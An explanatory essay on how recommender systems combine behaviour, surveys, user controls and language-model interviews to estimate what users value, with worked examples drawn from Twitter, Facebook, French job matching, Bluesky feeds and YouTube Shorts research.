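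## Combining behaviour with surveys, controls and conversation

Participants in the month-long chatbot study rated the model after every conversation, but few people would answer questions about every post in a feed. A typical platform therefore has few explicit answers and an enormous record of behaviour, and its engineers can use the answers to interpret the behaviour.

### Calibrating clicks with one button

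In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) combined a user control with other behaviour to estimate whether people valued Twitter notifications that recommended tweets. They used three days of data on millions of users, who could press "See less often" when they saw such a notification inside the app. They assumed that nobody presses this button on a notification they value, and the rest of their method depends on that assumption. They treated value as a yes-or-no fact that Twitter couldn't observe, and estimated its probability from the user's other actions.

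Twitter sent some notifications at random and let an algorithm pick others. The researchers assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the algorithm's. Suppose, for illustration, that users click on 6 per cent of the random notifications and 10 per cent of the algorithm's. They should also click on 6 per cent of the algorithm's unvalued notifications, so they must click on 14 per cent of its valued ones for the average to be 10 per cent. Of every 20 clicks on the algorithm's notifications, 14 are then on valued ones, or 70 per cent.

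The "See less often" button helps to estimate how reliably other behaviour, such as a like, shows that a user valued a notification. Of 100,000 clicked notifications, 30,000 are unvalued. If users press the button on 300 of them, they press it on 1 per cent of the unvalued ones. Suppose users also liked the tweet in 10,000 of the clicked notifications, and pressed the button on 5 of those. At a rate of 1 per cent, 5 presses imply that 500 of the 10,000 were unvalued, so there is a 95 per cent chance that a user valued a notification whose tweet they liked.

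For Twitter, the model gives each notification a 50 per cent chance of being valued before it uses any data on behaviour.

| What the user did | Chance that they valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicked on it | 65% |
| Watched the video | 77% |
| Followed a link | 84% |
| Replied | 93% |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 95% |
| Turned off notifications | 0% |

The model can also learn from combinations of behaviour, which a simple weighted sum can't. When people spent a long time on Twitter after opening a notification from their phone's home screen, there was a 91 per cent chance that they valued the notification. If they were already in the app when they clicked on it, the chance was 64 per cent, presumably because many of them would have stayed anyway.

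An earlier version of the model estimated that a click had only a 32 per cent chance of indicating value, as if clicking were a bad sign. It did not account for the fact that people often click on a notification to see what it is before they press "See less often". The researchers corrected this, but they judged the model mainly by whether its estimates looked reasonable. They suggest comparing the estimates with survey answers, which would be a stronger test.

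The assumption about the button is plausible but not certain. A football fan might press "See less often" on a match report because they have recorded the game and don't want to know the score. The method also assumes that when people click a notification they don't value, they are equally likely to press the button whether or not they liked the tweet. But someone who likes a friend's dull tweet out of politeness may be reluctant to press it. If such people press it a tenth as often as others, the 5 presses in the example imply 5,000 unvalued tweets, and the 95 per cent falls to 50.

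### Asking about single posts

Surveys let a platform ask users directly whether they value what they see. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. Five of those platforms were already surveying users about individual posts, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time.

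Platforms usually show these surveys to a random sample of users, so the answers don't come only from people who tend to use feedback buttons. Engineers then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer, much as they predict clicks. One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers.

That is a weak correlation, but it can still help. If predictions and answers follow bell curves, the post with the highest predicted answer out of 100 will on average get an answer 0.5 standard deviations above the mean. Perfect predictions would give 2.5. (People's answers are partly noise, so the predictions may track what they want somewhat better than they track the answers.)

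In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, engineers added predictions of whether users would say a post was "worth your time" to the ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with whether users kept coming back, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

Small changes in survey wording can affect the answers. Platform staff often found that answers differed greatly between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also struggled to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. To address this, one YouTube survey offered "not good" and four degrees of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding".

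A company can also choose the wording that gives the result it wants. According to former employees, Facebook asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can look for an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial decision to show some posts less often. If a platform tries twenty questions and keeps the one that agrees with its existing policy, users' answers provide little independent support for that policy.

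### Scores for quality

Many platforms also score posts for quality, for example with paid raters or software that detects clickbait. A post's score is the same for every viewer, so it reflects someone else's view of what is worth showing rather than the viewer's own revealed or stated preferences.

Even so, quality scores seem to help keep users in the long run. Facebook removed several of these scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube gave less prominence to tabloid-style videos, viewing time had fallen by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

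Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A test that short would probably have favoured clickbait in both cases. The longer tests still measure success by use, so they can't show whether people were better off.

### Controls that few people touch

Users can also tell a platform what they want through settings and buttons. On most of the platforms at the workshop, no more than a few per cent of users did so, except by following accounts. One platform increased use of its controls as much as tenfold with methods such as showing a control on every post.

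People who don't use a control may still be dissatisfied. An internal document from Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, reported that 0.72 per cent of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on. When Meta hid the numbers by default, 35 per cent left them hidden. The share who prefer not to see like counts could be close to either figure or somewhere in between.

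Rare signals can still be informative. In 2022, Facebook found that people used about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. But when engineers used "lightweight" negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, to predict what people would dislike, survey ratings of whether posts were worth users' time rose by 3.3 per cent and inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10 per cent. The platform X similarly applies a heavy penalty to posts it predicts users will report.

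Once controls affect what others see, people have a reason to misuse them. Some report or block posts they disagree with so that fewer people see them. Platforms respond by capping the influence of such signals or by giving less weight to users who seem untrustworthy. Random surveys are harder to manipulate because nobody can choose to receive one. But creators can learn what gets a high score from the model that predicts survey answers. If videos with tearful endings tend to score well, creators will add tearful endings, even to videos that nobody would rate highly. The platform then has to keep collecting new answers, or selecting for high predicted scores will make them a poor guide to what people want, as happens with engagement.

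### Working back to a state of mind

These methods mostly treat the link between behaviour and wants as a statistical pattern to learn. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that engineers also need a psychological account of how the behaviour came about. They compare the task to sonar, where a submarine commander cannot work out what is nearby from the time an echo takes to return without knowing some physics, such as the speed of sound in water. Similarly, an engineer cannot infer what a person wanted from a click without some psychology.

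The same argument applies to expert judgement. An algorithm that learns from radiologists' reports predicts what a radiologist would say about an X-ray, but a hospital wants to know what the radiologist would conclude at their best. Errors may be up to 25 per cent more common at the end of a shift. More reports would help the algorithm predict tired radiologists' diagnoses, but wouldn't make those diagnoses correct. According to Kleinberg and Mullainathan, developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

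One proposal is to compare behaviours that take different amounts of thought. People click almost automatically, but finishing an article or writing a comment is more deliberate. If a type of post gets many clicks but few people read to the end, the clicks probably overstate how much people want it.

Comparing more and less deliberate behaviour has limits, because even commenting is partly automatic. Suppose people favour posts by members of their own ethnic group by 12 percentage points when tapping, 8 when clicking and 4 when commenting. If the bias keeps falling in a straight line, it disappears with slightly more thought. If it levels off, a bias of 3 points might remain however carefully people choose. An engineer can't tell from these data which is right, because they include no behaviour more deliberate than commenting. Estimating the remaining bias requires a theory that predicts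 how much deliberation reduces it, but most psychological theories predict only the direction of an effect.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also suggest asking a small group what they want, learning how their answers relate to their behaviour, and applying the result to similar people. For example, a survey might show that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of crisps a week while teenage athletes mostly don't. A smart pantry could then restock crisps differently for each group without surveying every owner. This would go wrong for a 50-year-old who doesn't regret eating more, so it works better for groups than for individuals.

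Kleinberg and Mullainathan don't expect a perfect method, and point out that imperfect ones have already been useful, as when eye-tracking studies helped engineers correct search rankings for position bias. But they acknowledge that most of the methods they want don't yet exist. The return-time model, which separates quick impulses from lasting value, is a later attempt at something similar. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also define what people want as what they would choose if they deliberated more, which favours reflective choices over impulsive ones from the start.

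### What an algorithm learns from hurried choices

If people choose differently in a hurry, an algorithm trained on hurried choices should learn different preferences. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested this with 981 Americans who each picked four films from a series of recommendations. Each recommendation came with a randomly assigned name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. The researchers told some participants they had only 5 minutes, with a clock counting down in milliseconds, and others that they had 15, which was plenty.

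Participants with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film when the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, and hurried participants were 3.1 points more likely. These effects aren't trivial, since people chose about 18 per cent of the films that members of other groups recommended. However, the difference between the hurried and unhurried participants could be partly due to chance.

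Agan and colleagues then trained one algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same people. The algorithm trained on hurried choices put films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher on average than the rest, while the one trained on unhurried choices put them about 1 place higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave less clear results. Participants favoured their own group by 0.5 points when hurried and 0.8 when not, but neither figure was distinguishable from zero. The algorithms still favoured the user's own group, by 3.3 places when trained on hurried choices and 1.9 when trained on unhurried choices.

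An algorithm can turn a slight preference into a large difference in rank. If it gives twenty films almost the same chance of being chosen, an advantage of half a percentage point can move one of them past most of the others. It also averages over many choices, which makes a small bias easier to detect. But these effects don't fully explain the second experiment, because its hurried participants showed no more bias than the others. That experiment is therefore weaker evidence that the algorithm's extra bias came from people choosing in haste.

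The researchers also looked at two Facebook algorithms. One ranks posts in the News Feed, where people say they act fairly automatically, and the other suggests new friends, which people say they think about more. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see each post near the top of their feed. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, Facebook ranked those by friends of another race lower than those by friends of the user's own race. Posts by own-race friends in the bottom quarter of users' ratings ranked nearly as high as posts by other-race friends in the next quarter up.

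Agan and colleagues found no detectable bias of this kind in the friend suggestions. They found the same pattern in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims. This fits the idea that haste introduces bias, but the researchers acknowledge that the two algorithms differ in many other ways. Users may also have given fair-minded ratings to look good, although none of the 50 people the researchers asked guessed that the study was about race.

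### A job someone wants and can get

Even when people choose without haste or impulse, a record of their choices can rank their preferences wrongly if they can't always have what they choose. A person who applies for a job, for example, may not be hired. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, studied this problem with the French public employment service.

In their model, applying takes effort and rejection hurts, so people apply only if a job is attractive enough given their chance of getting it. The value of showing someone a vacancy is

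value = p × [−ln(1 − a)],

where a is the chance that they apply and p is the chance that they are hired if they do. (This form assumes that the unpredictable part of people's tastes follows a logistic distribution.) Here are three invented vacancies.

| Vacancy | Chance of applying | Chance of being hired after applying | Chance of both | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream job | 70% | 3% | 2.1% | 0.036 |
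| Good job | 50% | 10% | 5.0% | 0.069 |
| Easy job | 10% | 55% | 5.5% | 0.058 |

A system that ranks jobs by predicted applications would put the dream job first, and one that ranks them by predicted hires would put the easy job first, but the good job is worth the most. The first ranking leaves out how likely an application is to succeed. The second counts every hire as equally good, even though people who are keener to apply for a job also tend to gain more from getting it.

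The employment service had one system that matched vacancies to job seekers' stated criteria and another that predicted hires. In a first randomised experiment, job seekers responded better to recommendations that combined the two. The researchers then designed new systems, including one based on predicted applications and one that approximated the value formula. In a second experiment, both did much better than the original systems, especially in clicks and applications.

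When Bied and colleagues compared the two systems by the model's measure of welfare, the value-based system was only slightly better than the one based on applications. In this setting, predicting behaviour came close to serving people's interests, perhaps because people think harder about applying for a job than about tapping on a video. But the measure assumes that applicants know their chances of being hired and that their applications reflect what is good for them. It also ignores competition. If the system recommends the same good job to a thousand people, each person's chance of being hired will be far below 10 per cent.

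### Feeds built from an interview

Job criteria such as location, occupation and salary are fairly easy to put into a form. A good social media feed is harder to describe. Someone who asks for funny posts may not think to mention that they dislike sarcasm until they see some.

Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, had a language model interview people about what they wanted from their feed. It asked about the feed's purpose, then topics, then qualities such as tone, and offered examples. After each answer, people said how important that preference was. When one participant wanted to know what was happening in "my community", the interviewer asked where that was, and the participant answered northeast Ohio.

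The experiment's 400 participants first described a feed in their own words. The researchers then randomly assigned each person either to the interview or to a structured form, which listed similar things to consider and asked for a new description. A language model built a feed from each of the two descriptions, using up to 20,000 Bluesky posts. Participants saw the top 20 posts from each feed, side by side and in random order.

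| Source of the second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Structured form | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The form brought no reliable improvement. After the interview, people liked 56 per cent of the posts in the new feed and disliked 22 per cent, compared with 50 and 28 per cent for the feed based on their own description. So the interview questions seem to have helped more than the form's list of reminders.

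The improvement is modest, and more than a quarter of the people interviewed preferred their original feed. Some found the new one repetitive. The interviewer had no information about which posts were available, so it could encourage someone to ask for a combination that hardly existed. One Star Wars fan got fewer Star Wars posts after adding more requests.

The interview may also have changed what people wanted. People who had been interviewed gave lower ratings even to the feed based on their original description than people who had filled in the form gave to theirs. Participants often adopted the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. Popowski and colleagues conclude that people partly construct their preferences during the conversation. That could be good if the questions help people think, but a model that kept suggesting certain kinds of post could also steer what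 people want.

The study compared two feeds that people had described, so it can't show whether they would prefer either to a feed ranked by engagement. Participants may also have recognised the feed they had put more work into. They rated the feeds only once, straight away, and might have tired of them within a week.

### Reflection while scrolling

People's preferences for a feed change, but few people return to a settings page to update them. For *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a browser extension that asks people about their preferences while they watch YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos.

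A user of Compass writes preferences such as "see more science facts" or "avoid video games". For each upcoming video, a language model writes a description from the title, other details and three still images, and Compass measures how closely it matches each preference. Compass asks the user whether a video is the kind they meant only when the match is uncertain, because an answer is most useful then. It also suggests new preferences, such as after the user dislikes a video, and sometimes shows a summary of what they have been watching.

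The system removes videos that the user wants to avoid. If fewer than 6 per cent of recent videos match a "see more" preference, it searches for matching videos in a background tab, plays them and likes them so that YouTube will recommend more like them. If that doesn't work quickly enough, it inserts matching videos directly into the feed.

The researchers compared Compass with a simpler version in which users had to open a separate page to change their preferences or realign their feed. Eight people used Compass and seven used the simpler version, for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days.

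| Average per person | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing preferences | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Videos matching a "see more" preference | 49% | 20% |
| Share of viewing time spent on those videos | 59% | 21% |
| Feeling of control over the feed (rating) | 5.3 | 4.2 |

Users made most changes to their preferences in the feed. One user of the simpler version forgot it was there. This suggests that people leave controls alone partly because they don't see them, and that they will say more about what they want if an app asks at the right moment.

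It is less clear that they got more of what they would want on reflection. Compass puts matching videos into the feed, so a higher share of them mainly shows that the system works as designed. But these videos took up a larger share of Compass users' time than of their feeds, so their behaviour gives the stated preferences some support. Compass users also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but with 15 people these differences could be due to chance. The two versions didn't differ clearly in how many unwanted videos people saw. Barua and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts and paid them $80 each, so ordinary users might be less patient with the questions.

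Compass also makes YouTube's records harder to interpret. The extension plays science videos in the background, so the log will contain views and likes of videos the user never saw. An analyst who treated these as revealed preferences would conclude that the user had chosen to watch the videos, when the user had only said they would like to see more science videos.
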